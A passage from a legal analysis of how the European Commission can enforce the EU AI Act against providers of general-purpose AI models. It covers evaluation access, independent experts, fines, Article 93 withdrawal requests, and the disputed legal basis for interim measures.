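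The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust the model to answer them well, or work out what the Commission suspects.

### Industry's objections

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access "unlimited" and disproportionate. It wanted API access to be preferred and access to a model to be a last resort. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, objected that a standard based on employees' access would vary from one provider to another. It proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. Uuk (2026), from civil society, welcomed the draft as a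 meaningful clarification in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, but recommended seven improvements.

The final text of July 2026 requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which comes close to the wording that AI & Partners proposed. It also requires the Commission to state a time limit in its decision, a point that CCIA Europe had raised. But it keeps every form of access in the draft, including the access that employees have, and leaves the list open-ended. It also adds an obligation for providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

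CCIA Europe argued that these powers go beyond Article 92(3), which it quoted as allowing access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools". It left out the next words, "including source code", which show that the legislators expected intrusive access. Access to weights goes only a little further. The last-resort argument has more support in the Act, but only for evaluations of compliance, where the Commission must first try a request for information.

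The objection to switching off logs is stronger, because providers of models with systemic risk must by law protect those models against theft, and logs are one way to detect it. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that would keep the evaluation confidential while the logs stayed on. The Commission kept the power but now asks providers only to disable logging measures, not to "disable and remove" them. It may use the power only as far as necessary, so a provider could still offer such an environment and argue that it is enough.

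The Regulation gives providers no procedure for contesting the terms of access before they comply, an omission AI & Partners had also criticised. A provider can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but doing so does not automatically suspend it.

### Appointing independent experts

The Commission can have outside experts evaluate a model on its behalf. Ordinarily it publishes a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, waits for applications and chooses among them, which is too slow for an emergency. Article 4 of the Procedural Regulation therefore allows the Commission to set up a standing list of experts who have already answered such a call. It can then appoint an evaluator from the list without another selection procedure. The list is optional, so it helps in a crisis only if the Commission has already drawn it up.

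The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's public procurement rules. Panel members are probably the quickest choice, since they have already declared their interests and may not work for any AI provider during their term. CCIA Europe objected that the panel's job is to raise alerts and give advice, and that its members might not be impartial as evaluators. But Article 92(2) of the Act expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The panel's rules reduce this risk by releasing an appointed member from any other panel task that the appointment could compromise.

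Even with a list, the Commission has to check each expert's independence from the provider in question. It must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. These checks could exclude some of the best candidates, because people who know how to test the most advanced models have often done so for the companies that make them. Not every such contract disqualifies an expert under the Regulation, so the Commission has some discretion. It must also assess whether the expert can keep confidential material secure.

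CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert. The final text lets them submit reasoned observations, but these do not pause the evaluation, so a provider gains little by objecting just to delay it. The Commission may end an appointment on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails to meet the criteria, for example because of a conflict of interest.

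### Which steps have deadlines

The AI Office has binding deadlines only when it deals with the scientific panel. For most other steps, the Commission either sets the time limit itself or faces no limit.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provider reports a serious incident | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| AI Office decides on a qualified alert | Two weeks from a complete alert |
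| AI Office decides on the panel's request for information | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Commission responds to a downstream provider's complaint | None |
| Provider answers a request for information | Set by the Commission in each request |
| AI Office consults the Board | None |
| Commission appoints experts | None |
| Provider gives access to the model | Set by the Commission in each decision |
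| Commission completes an evaluation | None |

When the Commission sets a time limit, it must consider both the provider's right to be heard and the need for speed. A provider can ask for an extension before the time limit expires, and the Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. Time limits start on the working day after the event that triggers them, so if a request is sent on a Friday evening, the time limit starts on Monday.

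This flexibility lets the Commission act very quickly against a provider that cooperates, but it also means nobody can hold the Commission to a timetable if it moves slowly.

### The AI Office's capacity

How soon an evaluation produces a result depends on who is available to carry it out. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen said, in a parliamentary reply before the powers took effect, that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

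Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them. The Commission expected about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. It had also appointed the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as chief scientific adviser.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called in 2025 for 100 staff in the safety unit alone. Even if all the new posts went to that unit, it would probably remain below this figure. Besides evaluating models, its staff also read providers' safety reports, hold compliance talks and follow up incidents. The Commission maintains that it has the structures and skills to use its powers, but by early December it had yet to demonstrate this with an evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

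Money is not the only obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that staff must be EU citizens, that there is pressure to balance nationalities, and that few Europeans have the necessary expertise. The Code's drafters pointed to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which recruits directly from AI companies and pays technical staff well above usual government rates. Outside experts could fill some of the gap, because up to a fifth of the scientific panel may come from outside the European Economic Area and the Procedural Regulation sets no nationality requirement for evaluators.

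## Requests to reduce risk, restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The Commission can request action from a provider under Article 93 of the AI Act when it has evidence that the provider's model is dangerous or that the provider is breaking the rules. By early December 2026, it had not done so over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Article is short, and no EU court has interpreted it.

### What the Commission can request

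Article 93(1), in the European Commission's consolidated copy, allows requests "where necessary and appropriate". It has three points, each with its own measures and conditions.

| Point | What the Commission may request | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
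| (c) | Restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Articles 53 and 54 set out the ordinary duties of model providers. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models need neither the documentation nor the representative unless the model has systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Under point (a), the Commission could, for example, ask a provider to complete its documentation, but such measures rarely help in an emergency.

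Point (b) is about the danger itself. If evaluators found that a model helps untrained people produce a pathogen despite the provider's safeguards, the Commission could request stronger filters or closer monitoring of users. The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern", but the phrase seems to require more than a suspicion and less than proof that harm will follow. The concern must come from an evaluation, so even a convincing incident report or alert from the scientific panel is not enough under point (b).

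Point (c) matters most in a crisis. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from several parts of the world. Only seven contained a binding requirement on stopping an AI system or service, and point (c) was the only binding provision that applied to general-purpose models themselves. Perez also notes that the power is limited to a model's availability on the market, and that no EU authority can itself press the "stop button" that the Act requires in high-risk systems. If an agent built on the model is already running on a customer's computers, the Commission has to act through the model's provider.

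Points (b) and (c) overlap, because restricting a model can also reduce its risk. If the Commission wants a provider to switch off a model's ability to search for software flaws, it could describe the measure as either mitigation or a restriction. Only mitigation requires an evaluation, so a provider could object that the Commission had called the measure a restriction to avoid evaluating the model.

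### Whether a withdrawal requires an evaluation or a breach

Read literally, point (c) lets the Commission request the recall of any general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, whenever this is necessary and appropriate. Point (b) supports this reading because it contains a condition that point (c) lacks, and a court may well assume that the legislators left it out on purpose.

But the Commission would then, oddly, need an evaluation before it could ask for a better filter, but not before it asked the provider to take the whole model off the market. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also suggests a narrower power. It presents all these measures as ways to enforce "compliance with the obligations" of providers, so a provider could argue that the Commission must at least have found a breach. The recital also mentions risk mitigation "in the case of identified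 systemic risks as well as" restriction, withdrawal and recall. This could be read as requiring an identified risk for all of them, though the sentence is loosely worded and a recital cannot add a condition that the Article lacks.

Point (c) contains neither of the two thresholds that commentators assume for market measures. According to Lawfare, Article 93 applies when the AI Office identifies non-compliance or serious systemic risk, and market measures are for the most extreme case. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says they are reserved for "serious cases".

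The principle of proportionality probably fills most of this gap. EU authorities may go no further than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, and the words "necessary and appropriate" apply that principle to every request under Article 93. The Commission would have to show which danger or breach it wants to end, and why a milder measure would not be enough. If a provider had failed to publish its training summary, a recall would be very hard to defend, since a request under point (a) or a fine would normally be enough. If criminals were using a model to attack hospitals and the provider's filters had repeatedly failed, the Commission could justify a restriction much more easily.

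Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation sets a comparable rule for ordinary products. National authorities must have a product that poses a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would eliminate the risk. They must also assess the nature of the hazard and its likelihood. This rule does not bind the Commission here because the AI Act does not extend it to models, but a court could apply similar reasoning.

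On this view, point (c) does not formally require an evaluation or a breach. The Commission still needs evidence, and an evaluation will often be the best way to get it. But it could do without one if the provider's own incident report described how users had obtained working attack tools from the model and admitted that there was no fix yet. A test that only confirmed the report would take time and add little. A breach should not be necessary either, because a provider can follow every rule and still release a dangerous model. However, recital 164 counts most heavily against the Commission where there is no breach, and the provider would then have a serious argument in court.

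### The missing reference to Article 55

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to request that a provider improve its cybersecurity, test its model properly or report an incident, and these are the duties that matter most in a crisis. Lawfare and artificialintelligenceact.eu both paraphrase point (a) as if it covered a provider's obligations in general.

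The legislators may have left Article 55 out of point (a) deliberately, so that the Commission would have to evaluate a model before telling its provider how to reduce systemic risks. That would explain the omission for risk mitigation but not for reporting. In its guidelines, the Commission treats serious cyberattacks on the computers that hold a model as serious incidents that providers must report, even though the Act's definition does not mention them. If a provider concealed such an attack, the Commission would not need to evaluate the model to see that the report was missing, yet point (a) gives it no power to request the report. A drafting oversight is at least as plausible, since recital 164 refers to "the obligations" of providers without excluding any. The July 2026 amendments left the omission in place.

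The Commission has several ways around the problem. It can demand the missing information under Article 91, fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or evaluate the model and then request mitigation under point (b). Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, so a provider that refused to discuss a security failure might breach Article 53, which point (a) does cover. Point (c) does not refer to particular duties, so it does not exclude Article 55. But the Commission lacks a quick and mild formal request to correct a known breach of Article 55, and would often have to seek that result through talks.

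### Whether a provider must comply

One can ordinarily refuse a request, and Article 93 does not state that providers must comply. Articles 91 and 92 do require providers to comply with requests for information and for access to a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu points out. Unlike Article 91, Article 93 also does not specify what a request must contain.

A request under Article 93 is probably binding, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with it. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu traces the duty to comply to the general obligation to cooperate in Article 53(3). Perez and Lawfare describe Article 93 as a power to "require" measures. In an online answer about its new powers, the Commission instead wrote of "requiring" risk mitigation but "requesting" a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and WSGR Data Advisor makes the same distinction.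 That distinction has no basis in Article 93, which uses "request" for every measure.

A request is therefore binding in that the Commission can punish a refusal, but the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself, for instance by closing an API or deleting a model's weights. A footnote in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes a summary of this position: "Coercion, therefore, is not a Commission power, but compulsion is."

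The binding effect also helps providers, because a provider can probably ask the EU courts to annul a request if refusing it could lead to a fine. It could not challenge a mere invitation. The Commission would be wise to put any request under point (c) into a formal decision that states exactly what the provider must do and by when. A court is unlikely to uphold a fine for disobeying a vague request, especially since the Act does not define withdrawal or recall for models.

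### Structured dialogue and commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act sets no agenda or time limit for this dialogue. The Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in its guidelines, so it will usually talk to a provider first. But because the dialogue is optional, a provider cannot delay a request by insisting on one.

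The Commission can make a provider's commitments legally binding if they are offered in a structured dialogue, but not if they are offered in the AI Office's informal compliance talks. Article 93(3) allows this only for models with systemic risk, and only for commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level, so a promise about copyright does not qualify. If the Commission accepts the commitments, it makes them binding through a decision that also declares there are no further grounds for action.

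For example, a provider whose model is unusually good at finding flaws in power-grid software might offer to limit that ability to vetted security firms and to pay for outside tests. The Commission could accept quickly, because Article 93(3), unlike point (b), does not require a prior evaluation. The provider would avoid a finding that it had broken the law, and it would be unlikely to challenge the measure in court because it proposed the measure itself. Lawfare compares the mechanism to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies. It also warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

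As Perez explains, companies that signed the Code of Practice have already promised not to release a model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, if its systemic risks are not acceptable. Each company decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable, so the promise is weak on its own. In a dialogue, however, the Commission could press a company to apply the promise to a particular model and then make the resulting commitment binding.

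Under Article 6 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The Commission's power to fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment is less certain, because Article 101 does not list this among the grounds for a fine. The new *Article 75c*, which covers applications under the AI Office's supervision, expressly includes it. The Commission could argue that a provider that ignores a binding decision also breaches its duty to cooperate. It would have a stronger case if it formally requested the promised measure after the breach, because refusing a requested measure is a ground for a fine under Article 101.

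### The provider's right to be heard

Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, with the necessary adaptations. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the provider of it without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond.

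If the Commission told a provider on a Monday that it intended to request a withdrawal, the period would start on Tuesday and end on the Monday two weeks later, assuming no public holidays. The Commission could make the request the day after that. A structured dialogue could perhaps serve as the hearing, but only if the Commission had told the provider which measure it was planning and why.

The Commission can act without a hearing if the urgent need to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act makes one impossible. A model that is helping attackers shut down hospitals would be a clear case of such urgency. A risk the Commission had known about for two months probably would not be, since it could have heard the provider in that time. If the Commission does act without a hearing, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the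 measure.

Even in an emergency, the Commission might do well to give the provider a day or a few hours to comment. Article 18 does not mention a shortened hearing, but a provider that had some chance to respond would find it harder to convince a court that it had been treated unfairly. The provider may also know something that changes the decision, such as that other hospitals rely on the same model.

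The urgency exception only speeds up an ordinary request under Article 93. Interim measures have a separate basis in the Procedural Regulation.

### How large a fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of the following:

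- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds. Lawfare wrongly gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures over information and access. The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and it must be proportionate. The Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice.

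Lawfare calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The maximum is 3% of yearly turnover, so this implies a turnover of more than €300 billion. The calculation uses the whole group's turnover, but Article 101 refers only to the provider's, so a provider that belongs to a larger group might argue for a lower maximum.

### The procedure leading to a fine

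The Commission can request measures under Article 93 without first opening proceedings for a fine. If the provider refuses, the Commission can open such proceedings, but it must send the provider its preliminary findings before deciding on a fine. Under the Procedural Regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes, and the Commission can ignore anything submitted late.

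Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can also ask for access to the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file under confidentiality terms. Disputes about secrecy can slow the procedure. If the Commission wants to disclose material that a company considers secret, the company has a week to object, and the Commission must then give it at least another week's notice before disclosing the material.

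A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request long after a crisis, though this does little to help during the crisis itself. It has five years to impose the fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each step in its investigation restarts the five years, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when the case is before the Court. If a provider's refusal ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 2032 to fine it. A request for information in 2030 would move that date to 2035, and the last possible date would be in 2037. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the money.

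### Whether a fine can secure obedience within days

The Commission cannot impose a fine within days. Even if it skipped the hearing because of urgency and sent its preliminary findings the day after a refusal, it would have to give the provider 21 days to reply. Writing the findings, arranging access to the file and considering the reply would probably take months. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act also suggests that fines take months or longer. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules starting to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

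However, the prospect of a fine can influence a provider immediately, though how much depends on what compliance would cost. Three per cent of annual worldwide turnover is about eleven days' sales. If a provider earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, and all its EU turnover came from one model, the maximum fine would equal about eight weeks of its EU sales. Such a provider might prefer to pay the fine if it expected a withdrawal to last longer than that and considered only the money. The fine is a stronger deterrent for a company like Google, which earns most of its income from advertising, because the Commission could calculate it on all of the company's business, while a withdrawal would affect only the part that depends on the model.

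Providers also have reasons to comply besides fines, such as protecting their reputation and their relations with a regulator they will deal with for years. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic disputed the order, but withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A large provider may therefore comply quickly with an order it considers wrong. The example applies only partly to Europe, since the US government has far more influence over an American company than the Commission does.

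If a provider paid its fine and still refused to withdraw the model, the Commission would have to start again, issuing new preliminary findings and giving the provider another 21 days to reply.

### No daily penalties for model providers

Regulators often respond to continued refusal with periodic penalty payments, which add up until the company complies. Two texts give the impression that the Commission can impose them on model providers. Article 101 mentions "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when listing the factors that determine the amount, and the Procedural Regulation refers to such payments several times in its rules on limitation periods.

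Neither text contains a power to impose them, though. Article 101 authorises only fines, and rules on how to calculate a penalty or the time limit for imposing one do not create the penalty. The Procedural Regulation could not add the power, because an implementing regulation cannot create sanctions that the Act lacks. The references may be left over from an earlier draft or copied from another EU law.

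The Omnibus strengthens this conclusion. When the legislators expanded the AI Office's powers over applications in July 2026, they expressly authorised periodic penalty payments in Article 75c and set a daily maximum, but did not add a similar power to Article 101. The Commission can therefore use daily penalties to enforce an order about ChatGPT as an application, but not a request that OpenAI withdraw the underlying model.

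## Interim measures in urgent cases

When a model is doing harm quickly, the Commission may want it off the market before establishing exactly what the provider did wrong. Since 10 August 2026, Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation has allowed it to "order" interim measures, which are temporary and based on a first look at the evidence. This goes further than Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which only let the Commission "request" things from model providers. However, the power has a weak legal footing because the AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers.

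### From the draft to the final text

The Procedural Regulation is an implementing act, a law the Commission adopts to put an act of the Parliament and the Council into practice. In early December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission was drawing on precedents to prepare a single act on investigations, evaluations, confidentiality and sanctions. National officials were due to discuss it on 15 December. The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April.

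The draft procedure rules already contained the power to order interim measures. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes conditions that match the final text almost word for word, and PPC Land quoted the same restriction of the power to the period "before opening proceedings". In the final text, the Commission raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days and dropped the words that let it reopen a closed case "at any time". Neither change helps a provider facing an interim measure, because that order comes before any preliminary findings.

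In their comments, Uuk asked the Commission to extend the power in Article 5(3), and CCIA Europe asked for it to be deleted. The Commission did neither, and the committee of Member State representatives that votes on such acts supported the final text.

The recitals of the Procedural Regulation explain its rules on evaluations, fines, access to the file and limitation periods, but they do not mention interim measures. EU acts must state the reasons for them, though a court would probably not annul Article 5(3) for this omission alone. Still, if a provider asks where the power comes from, the Commission has no official explanation to cite.

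### What the Commission must show

Suppose a provider releases a model with systemic risk without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, and within a day outside researchers get workable instructions from it. To order an interim measure, the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision and show urgency, a risk of serious damage and, on a first look, an infringement of the AI Act.

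A case is urgent if waiting for the ordinary procedure would allow damage that the Commission could no longer repair. The EU's General Court applied this approach to interim measures in a competition case, *La Cinq* (1992). In the example, anyone who copies the instructions keeps them even if the provider withdraws the model a month later.

There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, including fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. The damage need not have occurred yet or be irreparable. Competition law is stricter. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that the Commission must show a risk of serious and irreparable harm in competition cases, which is a fairly high threshold. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk under the AI Act,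 but the Commission did not add this condition.

A *prima facie* finding means that, at first look, the evidence makes an infringement likely. In *La Cinq*, the General Court held that the Commission does not need the certainty required for a final decision. In the example, the provider's safety report might be enough if it contained no test for biological risks, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk.

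The finding can concern any duty in the AI Act that applies to the provider. This breadth is probably the most useful feature of Article 5(3), because it includes the duties in Article 55, which the Commission cannot enforce through a compliance request under Article 93(1)(a). If poor security had allowed thieves to copy a model's weights, the Commission could order the provider to secure the remaining copies immediately, without first evaluating the model.

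On a literal reading, Article 5(3) does not require the infringement to have caused the danger, so the Commission could stop a dangerous model because its provider had no copyright policy. A court would probably not accept this, since interim measures are meant to limit the damage from a suspected infringement until the Commission can deal with it properly.

The decision must give reasons and takes effect when the Commission notifies the provider. The provider can challenge it in the General Court and ask the court's president to suspend it while the case is pending. Such requests sometimes succeed. In 2001, the president suspended interim measures that the Commission had imposed on IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales, and the Commission later withdrew them.

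Article 5(3) leaves the list of possible measures open and gives only one example, preventing a model from being made available on the market. Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that the power also covers models already in use, but the final text does not confirm this. A provider could argue that "preventing" refers only to a future release, but the word "including" before the example makes this argument weak. That reading would also stop the Commission from using the power on the models most likely to be causing harm.

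### What the text leaves out

Competition law has had written rules on interim measures since Regulation 1/2003. Article 5(3) uses much of the same language but omits most of the accompanying rules.

| | AI models: Article 5(3) | Competition law: Regulation 1/2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at risk | Serious | Serious and irreparable |
| Stage | Before the Commission opens proceedings | No express limit |
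| Duration | No rule | A specified period, renewable |
| Hearing before the order | No rule | Required |
| Consultation of national authorities | No rule | Required, through an advisory committee |
| Penalty for disobedience | No rule | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; daily penalties |

Without a maximum duration, an interim measure could in theory last for years. The Commission does not have to open proceedings after making the order. The principle of proportionality would require it to lift an order that the danger no longer justified, but a provider might have to go to court to prove that the danger had passed. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by giving each order an expiry date and renewing the order if necessary.

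The AI Board has no role in interim measures, although the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. This saves time, but it also means the Commission could take a model off the market in all 27 Member States without hearing from any of them, including those whose hospitals or public services rely on the model.

Restricting interim measures to the period before proceedings could cause more trouble in practice. Uuk called this "an arbitrary constraint" that could leave the public exposed, because investigations of complex models take a long time and a serious risk may appear halfway through. Competition law has no such restriction, and the DSA instead provides for interim measures during proceedings.

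If the Commission opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expected, it might therefore lose the power to order interim measures over the same conduct. A court could avoid this result by reading "before opening proceedings" as "even before opening proceedings". That would suit the rule's purpose but stretch its wording. It would be safer for the Commission to decide before opening a case whether it needs an interim measure, and to use Article 93 for dangers that appear later. It is also unclear whether an existing order continues once proceedings begin, though it presumably does, since it would otherwise lapse just as the Commission took the case further.

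### The dispute over the legal basis

CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argues that Article 5(3) exceeds both the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, which it reads as allowing interim measures only against AI systems. An implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements, so the association wanted the provision removed. It also warned that stopping a model could affect a broad range of applications that depend on it.

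The claim about AI systems is overstated, because the legislators accepted market measures against models in Article 93(1)(c), as published on the European Commission's website. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can also order such a measure provisionally, before it has established the facts.

But CCIA Europe is right about the limits of implementing acts. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a legislative act can give the Commission implementing powers where uniform conditions are needed to implement it. In a 2014 case between the Parliament and the Commission about EURES, a European network for job seekers, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may provide further detail if this serves the general aims of the legislative act and is necessary or appropriate for carrying it out. The implementing act may not amend or supplement the legislative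 act, even on minor points.

Some powers are also so intrusive that only the legislators can create them. In 2012, the Court annulled a Council decision on patrols at the EU's sea borders, partly because it gave border guards powers to stop people and seize ships. The Court held that such powers could interfere so much with fundamental rights that the legislators had to be involved. Ordering a company to stop selling its product is less drastic than detaining someone at sea, but it limits the company's freedom to conduct a business and could ruin a developer with only one model.

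The Commission adopted the Procedural Regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act. Article 92(6) covers the arrangements and conditions for evaluating models, including the choice of experts. Article 101(6) covers detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Article 1 of the Procedural Regulation covers only these two subjects.

An order to stop supplying a model is not part of an evaluation. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called Article 92 "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". BSA was objecting to the idea that evaluators might modify a running model and did not comment on Article 5(3), but its description also applies to an order to stop supply.

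Article 101(6) is a more plausible basis, because interim measures are a familiar part of proceedings in other areas of EU law. But Article 5(3) applies only before the proceedings open, and those proceedings can lead to a fine but not to an order to withdraw a model. Article 93 provides for withdrawal but does not authorise the Commission to adopt implementing acts.

The legislators could have settled the matter in the Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, four months after the draft was published. They gave the AI Office detailed new powers over AI systems but left Articles 92 to 94 and 101 unchanged, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments shows. A provider could argue that the legislators would have added interim measures for models if they had wanted them. The Commission could answer that they knew of its plan and did not stop it. Neither argument is strong, because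 the legislators may not have considered the question.

### The argument from *Camera Care*

The Commission's best reply is that the AI Act already implicitly gave it the power to order interim measures, so Article 5(3) only sets out the conditions for using it. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *Camera Care* (1980). Camera Care, a UK retailer, had complained to the Commission that it could no longer obtain Hasselblad cameras. The competition regulation of the time, Regulation 17, allowed the Commission to order companies to end an infringement once it had found one, but did not mention interim measures.

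The Court held that the power to make final orders included the power to take interim measures indispensable to making those orders effective. Without such measures, a company could do so much damage during an investigation that the final decision would come too late to matter. The Commission could use this implied power only in urgent cases, where there was a risk of serious and irreparable damage to the party requesting the measure or of a situation intolerable for the public interest. The measure had to be temporary and go no further than the situation required. The Commission also had to respect the companies' procedural rights, and its decision had to be open to challenge in court.

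The reasoning transfers fairly well to dangerous models. A power to have a model withdrawn is of little use if criminals can copy what they need from it while the Commission is still gathering evidence. If the Commission has an implied power, the limits of Articles 92(6) and 101(6) matter much less, because the power comes from the AI Act itself. The conditions in *Camera Care* would also fill some gaps in Article 5(3), for example by requiring an interim measure to be temporary even though the text sets no duration.

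This reply faces serious difficulties, however. The Court in *Camera Care* allowed only indispensable measures, and the Commission can already act quickly by requesting a withdrawal under Article 93(1)(c). That provision does not expressly require an evaluation or a breach, and in an emergency the Commission can hear the provider afterwards. A broad reading of this power to request a withdrawal weakens the Commission's claim that it needs an implied power to order one.

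The Court also restricted the implied power in *Ford* (1984), in which the Commission had ordered Ford to resume supplying right-hand-drive cars to its German dealers. The Court annulled the order because an interim measure must stay within the framework of the final decision the Commission could make. If the final decision on a model is a fine under Article 101, the Commission cannot order the model's withdrawal as an interim measure. It would have to link the order to Article 93, and the Procedural Regulation is not based on that article.

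The legislators' later practice also counts against an implied power. They wrote interim measures into competition law in 2003 and into the DSA in 2022, both times with limits on duration and penalties for non-compliance. This suggests they now expect to decide such matters themselves.

On balance, if the Commission relies on Article 5(3) alone, providers have the better argument that the provision is invalid. The Commission would be much safer if it also cited Article 93(1)(c) in the same decision and showed that the conditions of both provisions were met, because the order might then survive even if the Court found Article 5(3) invalid. No EU court has ruled on the question, and a provider can argue that Article 5(3) is invalid when challenging the first order made under it.

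### The missing right to be heard

CCIA Europe also complains that Article 5(3) does not give providers a hearing. This objection is weaker because Article 94 of the AI Act (in Mishcon de Reya's copy) already gives model providers the hearing rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). These rights include a later hearing if the case is too urgent for one beforehand. The Commission cannot remove them by leaving them out of an implementing regulation.

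The Commission seems to have based the wording of Article 5(3) on the older Article 18(3). Article 18(3) allows an authority to skip the prior hearing because of urgency "based on health or safety requirements or other grounds relating to the public interests" that the relevant law covers. Article 5(3) refers to serious damage to "health, safety requirements, or other grounds relating to the public interest". Nobody can damage a requirement or a ground, so the phrase makes sense only as an adaptation of the earlier text.

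The resemblance supports the view that the provider's right to be heard still applies, but it does not help establish a legal basis for the Commission to act. Article 18(3) makes an exception to the duty to hear a company first, but the authority must already have the power to take the measure.

A later hearing may also help the provider less than it seems. Under Article 8 of the Procedural Regulation, a provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings, which the Commission issues in proceedings for a fine. A provider contesting an interim measure would have to rely on the reasons given in the decision. If those reasons were based on a confidential report from outside researchers, the provider might not be able to check whether the researchers had tested the right version of its model.

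The Commission gave Meta much more opportunity to respond in a recent competition case. According to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*, the Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's decision to keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. The Commission sent Meta formal objections in February 2026 and further objections in April, then ordered it on 9 June to restore access. Meta had let rivals back in March for a fee, but Steptoe reports that the Commission thought the fee shut them out as much as the ban had. Six months was quick for a competition case but would be far too slow if a model were helping people make weapons.

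### What happens if a provider disobeys

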